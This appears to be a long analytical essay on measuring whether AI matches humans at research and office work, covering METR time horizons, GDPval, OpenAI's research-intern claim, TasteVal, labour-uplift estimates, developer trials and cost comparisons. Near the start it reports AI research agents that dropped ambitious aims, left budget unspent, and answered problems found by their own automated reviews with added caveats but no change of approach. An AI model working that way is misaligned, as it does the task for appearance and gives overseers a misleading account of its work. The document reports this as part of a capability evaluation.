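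*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes an early test for that last possibility. Agents received the main research questions from two unpublished papers, so they couldn't have trained on the answers or found them online. They had six days, computing power for experiments and, according to R&D World, $3,000 to spend on model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

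The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or artificial data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half the budget unspent. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of changing their approach.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate run on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and newer models have since replaced both. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a nonprofit, STABL, that will repeat such tests regularly to get early warning of self-improvement.

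Passing the test would not settle the matter, because other bottlenecks might remain, such as computing power or data from the physical world. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if the remaining bottlenecks prove easy to remove, everyone should expect dramatic gains from AI improving AI.

One of Narayanan's judgments now looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics. In July 2026 he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which people connect apparently unrelated fields, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow domains. That autumn AI solved longstanding open problems, and by December Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, was covering proofs of the "VP versus VNP" conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

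The same results are much weaker evidence against the rest of the view. Proofs are easy to check once written, and Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid progress on checkable tasks alongside a "growing chasm" between those and open-ended work. The faster pace that METR estimated at Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks. A laboratory result would contradict the main claim only if it transformed a large part of the economy within a year or two. Confirming the claim would take decades, and the first essay is less than two years old.

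## Whether human-level performance can be measured

Whether an AI system is "human-level" depends on which people it is compared with, on which tasks, how much time and background knowledge each side gets, and how often the system must succeed. The invented system Unreliable gets ten in every hundred claims wrong. It does worse than the office's clerks, who get two wrong, but it would beat trainees who got twelve wrong.

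### How METR calculates a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI completes at a set success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays specialists, who have about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, although METR has to estimate some lengths. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.

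The curve is logistic. If *t* is the task's length and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success *p* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length *h* gives a chance of exactly one half. The 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*b*), so it is always shorter.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, which imply that *b* is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5 would still complete about a quarter of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp cutoff.

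An agent can also be much more reliable on some tasks at its 50% horizon than on others of the same length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks not to give it could rely on it far more than the 50% figure suggests.

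The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### One system, different verdicts

If a threshold requires AI to match specialists on two- or three-hour tasks, whether GPT-5 meets it depends on what counts as matching them.

| Reading of GPT-5 | Time horizon | Two-hour threshold | Three-hour threshold |
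|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success, original tasks | 2 h 17 min | met | not met |
| 80% success, original tasks | 25 min | not met | not met |
| 50% success, January 2026 tasks | about 3 h 30 min | met | met |
| 50% success, people 2.3 times as fast | about 1 h | not met | not met |
| 50% success, people 2.3 times as slow | about 5 h 15 min | met | met |

The last three rows apply published adjustments to the first row. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

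ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated the factor of 2.3 in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by assuming that METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one specialist typically differs from another. ErnestScribbler also counted the attempts in which specialists failed. METR's averages leave these out, so a task that defeats most of the people who try it can look short. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

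The comparison also depends on which tools people can use. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the same idea to another set of machine-learning tasks, compares AI with a median AI researcher who has no AI assistance, while METR let people use AI on some of its research tasks. People finish sooner with AI assistance, so the tasks count as shorter and the same model gets a lower horizon.

Background knowledge has a similar effect. METR's specialists are new to each task, so METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. An engineer who had worked on the same software for a year would probably need less time, so the AI's time horizon would be shorter if measured against that engineer.

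The right success rate depends on the use. A comment on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, suggests that people need a higher rate where they can't easily check the result or where failure would have serious consequences. The insurer's clerks settle 98% of claims correctly, but METR does not publish a horizon near that rate. Measuring success at 99% would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

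Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

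Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. This matters less for a performance test than for a claim about pace, such as Anthropic's doubling, because a performance test only has to establish whether the AI does better or worse than the people it is compared with.

### Horizons longer than a working day

METR originally found that AI models' time horizons doubled about every seven months. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time for recent models was about three and a half months.

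At that pace, models soon exceeded what the tasks could measure. In March 2026 Cotra wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had guessed how long humans would take on many of them, and the model could already do nearly everything in the set. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

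METR published new measurements on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). But most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates. Timing specialists on week-long tasks is slow and expensive, and will become more so as the tasks grow to months.

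The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any single measurement. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the earlier data, the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human times were treated, because an error that affects all the tasks equally shifts every model's horizon by the same factor. The trend could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger specialists, which would make the long tasks look too short compared with the easy ones. A threshold such as "AI can do month-long tasks" depends on the level of the horizon, for which the evidence is weaker.

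METR also added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Faisal adds that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". If none of the designs was useful, the bar must have been set below the level of usefulness. The improvement is still real, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate how fast models are improving.

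### Why no known horizon marks the Automated Coder

Time horizons were a poor guide to the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's milestone for replacing software engineers, because nobody knew what horizon such a system would have. In August, Lifland and colleagues said it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

The choice of horizon greatly affects the date. If the horizon starts at one working week and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month in about seven months, a working year in about 20 months and ten working years in about 32. Two forecasters who accept all of METR's data could disagree by two years just because one requires month-long tasks and the other requires ten-year ones.

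An AI might be unable to replace engineers however long its time horizon on METR's tasks, because those tasks are much tidier than an engineer's job. They come with clear instructions and a computer scores them, while engineers have to find out what colleagues want and write code that other people can maintain. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

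An AI that could replace human workers might not have a finite time horizon, meaning a task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Some jobs, such as keeping a company's software working, have no fixed end, and an AI that did as well as people at every task length might never fall to that rate. Forecasters also disagree strongly about how quickly AI would reach this level. An AI that can manage a one-year project may need to learn very little more to manage a ten-year one, in which case the last doublings of the time horizon would come much faster than the first.

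### Judging the finished work

OpenAI's GDPval, published in 2025, compares AI and human work directly, without converting difficulty into time. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Other professionals in the same occupation compared an AI's result with a person's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The best model in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71%.

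The 71% figure does not by itself show better-than-human performance in office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A GDPval judge chooses between two documents, and a model can win most of those comparisons while losing the others badly. An employer decides whether a piece of work is good enough to use, and may reject it for one serious mistake. GDPval's tasks also come with written instructions and the necessary files, so the model doesn't have to work out what the client needs.

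### OpenAI's automated research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met this goal. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition covers the type and length of task, but it specifies no success rate and no limit on how much direction a person may give. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, took the measurements and graded itself.

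Much of the evidence concerned activity. In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, up from less than one before June. This figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds a full workday, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output for each human day. Each researcher who ran experiments was also running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown a great deal too.

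OpenAI also measured success rates for tasks grouped by how long it estimated a person would need, using an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded. These rates generally rose between January and July. Over six months, however, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

A second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) separated out the tasks that agents had completed without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

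| Estimated human time | Completed without help, March | Completed without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varied even more by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks for monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those for writing the code that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

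On these figures, agents at OpenAI completed half of their tasks unaided only when the tasks were about three hours long or shorter. On METR's tasks, the comparable length was about a working week, more than ten times as long. The gap is wider at higher reliability. The writer and investor Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate 80% horizons on their real work, which Faisal reports as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the longer horizons from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, but OpenAI also found that its models do less well on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

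Some of the gap may come from how OpenAI counts. A researcher might step in to save ten minutes when the agent would have succeeded without help. But the September figures exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removes much of the work that is hard to judge. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and they may choose harder ones as the agents improve.

It is easier to tell whether OpenAI has an automated intern by its own definition than whether the system is as good as a human intern. The definition allows for supervision, and agents do carry out well-defined tasks under supervision. But OpenAI did not report giving the same tasks to human interns, who might also fail many of them or need help with more than half.

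### Choosing which experiments to run

Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning. Deciding what to try next depends on research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests two parts of research taste, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but not choosing the problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark also separates taste from coding. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and another AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. They recruited 24 experts to work through the same coding agent without any other AI help. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the standard. Each run could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours.

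A model's score is its compute multiplier, which is the best expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time for the same result. GPT-4 (2023) scored 0.03 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.84. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so on average it matched the best expert's results in less than half the computing time. The multiplier had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled every three months.

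The same runs show no acceleration if one ignores computing time and compares only the final results. By that measure, the models' scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, although newer models reach good results much sooner.

Whether a model beats the experts can depend on how much it knows about the scoring. In the standard version, models can see each attempt's score on practice data. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks, which resembles much real research, where people have to invent their own measure of success. The multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. But the result shows how a system could pass as human-level on a problem only when it has a clear measure of success.

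Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to look for original ideas in 540 of the models' submissions by comparing them with the published literature. None contained a new structural component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The experts' submissions didn't contain any either. Of these, 20% were standard recipes, 72% were combinations of known methods and 8% were modifications. The tasks evidently reward good use of known ideas, so they can't show whether people or AI are better at inventing new ones.

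People were better than Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was real. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while experts in the strongest human runs first repeated one to measure how much the score varied, then ignored improvements smaller than that.

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that small experiments with quick, clean scores are easier than much of the work at an AI company. If all of research taste is improving at the rate they measured, the median date for superintelligence in the AI Futures Project's model, with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, moves from mid-2030 to late 2028. The forecast could therefore depend heavily on the part of research taste they did not test, choosing which problems are worth solving.

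### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

Performance in mathematics can be measured without a panel of judges, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Open problems also provide a human baseline, since even the best mathematicians haven't solved them. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record for a whole year was four. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and proved the main result in Lean.

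On these mathematical problems, AI has outperformed the best people by any reasonable standard. But METR's method could not assign the problems a length, because it relies on human completion times and no human has solved them. The count of solved problems doesn't provide a success rate either, because it omits the problems that AI tried and failed to solve. We therefore can't tell from it on what share of problems AI would surpass mathematicians.

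AI may not be equally good at all parts of research. As Newsroom America explains, developers can train models by reinforcement learning where a computer can check the answers, but this is harder where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. Automatic checking also makes AI easier to measure, so the best measurements tend to come from the work where AI is strongest.

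### Which parts of research can be compared with people

Epoch AI divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing the results and communicating them. Evaluators can already compare AI with people at building code and datasets and at running experiments, as long as they specify which people, what success rate and how much help is allowed. They can also compare them at designing and interpreting experiments once someone has chosen the problem and a way to score the answer.

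Deciding what to work on is much harder to test. A research direction may take years to produce results, and a laboratory that chooses one never finds out what the alternatives would have produced. Researchers could judge proposals from people and AI without knowing who wrote them, as GDPval's judges do with finished work. That would measure whether AI can persuade experts that an idea is promising, but experts are often wrong about which ideas will succeed.

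Researchers can determine definitively whether AI meets a threshold for matching people at coding, or at finding the best experiments for a given problem, but they can't yet do this for AI research as a whole, because it includes choosing the problems.

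## Whether AI is faster and cheaper than the people it replaces

People use "speed" in four senses when they discuss AI and work, and they often offer evidence for one as if it supported another. Anthropic's work in 2026 provides an example of each:

- Time to finish one task. When an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause in about two hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Such work normally takes two to three days, so Claude was roughly 8 to 12 times as fast.
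- Number of copies working in parallel. On one safety research problem, a group of Claude agents worked 800 hours between them.
- Labour uplift. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it.
- Pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before.

An AI can be fast in the first two senses without being fast in the other two. If a team is waiting three weeks for a training run to finish, an agent that fixes a bug in two hours instead of two days may not help the team finish the next model any sooner.

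### Ten times the staff, or the same staff ten times faster

Suppose a chemist has to do ten experiments in order and needs a day's thought after each result to plan the next. A chemist who thinks ten times as fast finishes the thinking in one day instead of ten. Ten ordinary chemists still need about ten days, because nobody can plan the fourth experiment before seeing the third result. The other nine can start other lines of experiments, but some of those will overlap and most will be less promising than the first. Adding people helps as much as adding speed only when the work can be split into independent parts, such as labelling ten thousand samples.

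Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, defines two quantities by what a company would accept in place of its AI. "Serial labor acceleration" is another name for labour uplift. "Parallel labor acceleration" is how many times larger the company would have to be, if the new staff were as skilled and well informed as the existing staff. Redwood Research considers a given serial acceleration much more valuable than a parallel acceleration of the same size. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research as much as it has just by hiring, however many people it added.

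Adding copies of an AI system, like adding staff, brings a less than proportional uplift. A developer that runs a million copies gets much less than a million-fold uplift, unless each copy also works much faster than a person.

Two other measures are often mistaken for uplift. One is how much longer the work done with AI would have taken without it. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. By this measure AI sped up the work about fifty-fold. But Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not otherwise have happened, so without AI it would have gone without them rather than spend four years of an engineer's time. The other measure is the share of work that AI does. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, but that doesn't make the engineers five times as productive,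 because typing code is only part of their job.

### From the pace of progress to labour uplift

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up progress by the same factor. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the atomic bomb would not have arrived in half the time, because they would still have had to wait for enough uranium and plutonium.

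Cotra worked backwards in November from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Call software's share of progress *f*, and let training compute, which supplies the rest, keep growing as before. If software improves *s* times as fast as it used to, the overall pace is

*f* × *s* + (1 − *f*)

times the old one. For this to equal 2, *s* must be (1 + *f*)/*f*.

If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the square-root rule applies, so a software uplift of *s* requires a labour uplift of *s*².

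| Software's share of progress | Software progress needed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| two thirds | 2.5 times | 6.25 |
| one half | 3 times | 9 |

These figures apply when the acceleration begins, and the uplift has to keep growing after that as the easy ideas run out. Suppose software efficiency used to double once a year and now doubles 2.5 times a year. After three months, it is 0.375 doublings ahead of the old path. If the returns to research effort, *r*, are 1.5, the uplift needed to hold the new pace has by then risen from 6.25 to about 9, and after six months it is 12.5. Cotra's estimate of the uplift in late 2026 is "maybe" 10, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

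The result is lower if AI caused only part of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Using 1.7 instead of 2 in Cotra's formula gives a starting uplift of between 4.2 and 5.8.

A more serious objection is that Cotra's calculation may credit labour with progress that came from extra computing power for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive. If software supplies two thirds of progress, for example, doubling experiment compute relative to its previous path would halve the starting uplift, from 6.25 to about 3.1. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

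METR had rejected faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that doesn't answer Tadepalli's argument, which is about experiments. Anthropic could help settle the question by publishing how much computing power its researchers use for experiments. If AI made the extra computers worth buying, some of what they produced may be attributable to AI. But that doesn't make the researchers any faster, and the calculation is meant to measure labour uplift.

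### How much uplift it takes to double the pace

Other estimates of the uplift needed to double the overall pace range from about 5 to about 40.

| Estimate | Uplift needed | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | about 5 | labour matters slightly more than compute; no allowance for diminishing returns |
| AI Futures Project's model | about 8 | a similar model with different constants |
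| Cotra | about 10 | labour and compute matter equally; several months of diminishing returns |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 | an unpublished model |

In Redwood Research's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and software supplies two thirds of overall progress. Doubling the overall pace therefore requires software to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or 5.3. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research considers quite different ones somewhat plausible. The required uplift would be 3.7 if labour's exponent were 0.7, and 21 if it were 0.3.

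Researchers' accounts suggest a lower exponent. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers imagined having abundant AI labour, and most named the running time of experiments as the main limit on progress. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. But people who spend their days waiting for results may underestimate how much better they could choose experiments if they had ten times as long to think.

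The figure for the AI Futures Project's model is Redwood Research's interpretation of that model. Redwood Research describes its own calculation as a simplified version of the model "with somewhat different constants". Lowering labour's exponent from 0.55 to 0.44 is enough to account for the gap, since it raises the result from 5.3 to 8.

Anthropic's figure of about 40 comes from its system card for Mythos Preview, which reported a fourfold productivity uplift and estimated that doubling overall progress would take "roughly an order of magnitude" more uplift. In Redwood Research's model, a requirement of 40 implies an exponent of about 0.25, so extra labour would achieve very little without extra computers. Redwood Research also suggested that the survey behind the fourfold figure may have captured a general impression rather than labour uplift, in which case the 40 would be a survey score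 and couldn't be compared with the other estimates.

Later events suggest that 40 is too high as a measure of labour. By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12. If METR is right that the pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, then an uplift well below 40 was enough to cause most of that increase.

### What people say about their own productivity

Self-reported uplift rose quickly during 2026. One of Anthropic's earlier system cards gave a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3 among heavy users, according to a discussion started by wunan on the forum LessWrong, where some participants did not believe it. The median of 4 followed in March. The question covered output on projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work they took on only because AI made it easy. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be "somewhat lower",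 because respondents may not have thought hard about the definition and developers tend to overestimate such gains.

Redwood Research estimated with low confidence that the true uplift in April was about 1.55, and 1.75 for engineering work alone. The disagreement matters because an uplift of 4 would have moved Redwood Research's median forecast for the Automated Coder from four years away to about 1.3.

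Answers to METR's survey of 349 technical workers, conducted from February to April 2026, depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but three questions about the value of the work gave medians between 1.4 and 2. METR had expected a gap between speed and value, but not such large differences among the value questions, two of which were meant to be equivalent.

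METR also examined the seven people who gave answers of 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see the finished work of only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave lower estimates than any other group. They knew about the organisation's earlier research on this kind of overestimate, which may have made them more accurate or merely more cautious. The sample is unlikely to be typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

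Cotra notes that the uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in November is surprisingly close to the calculated 10. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because staff may have overstated their uplift. If they did so by the same factor as Redwood Research thought they had in the spring, the true figure was about 4.6, less than half of what Cotra's calculation requires. That would still be a very large gain, and close to what Redwood Research thinks is enough to double the pace.

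### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also tracks how much code its engineers merge, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had before 2025. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the uplift implied by the increase. Kwa (2026) first assumes that researchers used to split their time evenly between code and everything else, that the two matter equally, and that AI helps only with code. Research output then rises with the square root of code output, so an eightfold increase in code output multiplies research output by about 2.8.

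Code may be a poor substitute for the rest of the job, in which case more of it would hardly help. Kwa answers that people would then write less code. The calculation allows for this by varying how easily coding and other work can replace each other, and it assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly.

| How well code replaces other work | Coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Time spent coding | Uplift |
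|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

In the first row, AI has made coding much faster, and researchers use the time they save for other work. In the last row, the speed-up is smaller, but researchers spend most of the day on code. The uplift barely changes between the two. It depends much more on the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If that share was 30% instead of half, an eightfold increase in code implies an uplift of about 1.9 in the simple version of the model.

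The bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for the central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.1. Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the rise, because output per person went from 2.5 to 8 times the old level within half a year, when AI was already writing most of the code.

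Some of the new code is also code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Engineers would then be producing roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and the uplift would be about 1.6. Code for commercial products further complicates the estimate, because it can earn Anthropic money without speeding up its research.

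Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, which counts no benefit from AI outside coding. This fits Anthropic's statement in April that AI was well short of doubling its overall progress, because under Redwood Research's formula an uplift of 2.5 raises the overall pace by only about 40%. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by having AI remove the padding from samples of old and new code and comparing what remains.

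### METR's trials of software developers

A randomised trial avoids both problems, because it compares how long people take with and without AI. METR ran the best-known one from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster.

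This result is out of date for current tools, but the gap between what developers reported and what was measured is still the best reason to distrust self-reports. The developers had done the tasks themselves only weeks or months earlier, and they were wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

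| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later results are consistent with AI having no effect on speed, and METR considers them a poor guide to the true effect. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

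All of this probably makes AI look less useful than it was. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have made the problem worse. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially and that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

The method is failing as the answer becomes important, because a trial needs people who will work without AI, and fewer will agree to that as AI helps them more. METR's alternatives include shorter and better-paid trials and giving everybody the same fixed task. Until someone runs a better trial, the evidence supports an uplift at Anthropic of more than 1.5 by mid-2026 and probably more by November, but it can't distinguish an uplift of 4 from one of 10.

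### What "cheaper than a worker" has to include

Thompson (2026) argues in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that firms will hand work to AI when it costs less than a person, regardless of what it can do in a demonstration. Most cost comparisons start with an hourly rate. In *Agent经济学拐点*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 赵 cites figures from Fabrizio Serafini, an investor at the venture-capital firm a16z: an AI agent that operates a computer costs $6 to $8 an hour to run, compared with about $10 for an outsourced worker in India and $30 to $45 for an American back-office worker. On a benchmark of ordinary desktop tasks, the best agent completed 85%, compared with about 72% for human testers.

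An hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a worker's, though, because the agent may take more or less time over a task and fails 15 tasks in every 100. Serafini warns that office processes need every step to succeed, and that deployment depends on systems for checking the work and handling errors. Those systems add to the cost of using an agent.

Suppose an American office worker who costs $40 an hour takes 15 minutes to process a form and always gets it right. An agent takes the same time but costs $7 an hour. The worker spends three minutes checking each of the agent's forms and redoes any that are wrong.

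| Cost per form | With the agent | Worker alone |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | $1.75 | – |
| Checking | $2.00 | – |
| Processing by hand (15 in 100 with the agent) | $1.50 | $10.00 |
| Total | $5.25 | $10.00 |

The saving is just under half, although comparing hourly rates alone would put it above 80%. It disappears if checking takes a little over ten minutes instead of three. It also nearly disappears if the worker misses one failure in ten and each missed failure costs the office $300, because the total then rises to $9.60.

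The agent compares less favourably with an outsourced worker. A worker who costs $10 an hour and needs no checking processes a form for $2.50. The agent costs 30% less per hour but more than twice as much per form. Many outsourced workers do need checking, though, and a fair comparison would include that cost.

In this example, people account for two thirds of the cost of using the agent, which is close to a real estimate. EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026) reports that, for a customer-service task in banking, McKinsey attributed 70–75% of variable running costs to human oversight and 20–25% to tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge. If McKinsey is right, reducing the need for human checks would save the bank far more than making the AI free, which would cut variable costs by a quarter at most.

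Automatic tests can't always replace human checking. METR's *Notes* summarise a study of code by AI agents that passed a standard benchmark's tests. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it. If half of the agent's forms in the example needed redoing, the cost per form would be $8.75.

### Falling prices and rising bills

The same AI work gets cheaper as developers learn to do it with fewer computers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI did all AI research, a company could run 100 times as many automated researchers within months or years at today's rate of efficiency gains. Each one's work would cost a hundredth as much if the computers cost the same. A system that narrowly fails the cost test could therefore pass it soon afterwards without getting better at the work.

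Companies' AI bills have nevertheless been rising, because they buy newer models and give them longer jobs. An agent usually has to reprocess the record of its earlier steps at each new step, so doubling the number of steps can more than double the cost. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some heavy users ran up monthly bills above $150,000, and that Uber's engineers had spent the company's entire 2026 AI budget by April. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said his team spent far more on computing than on employees.

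These bills don't show that AI costs more than people for the same work. Catanzaro's team does research in deep learning, which needs a great deal of computing power whoever writes the code. An engineer who spends more than a salary on AI may produce more than two engineers would. But some of the spending is wasteful. Landymore describes technology workers competing to use the most tokens.

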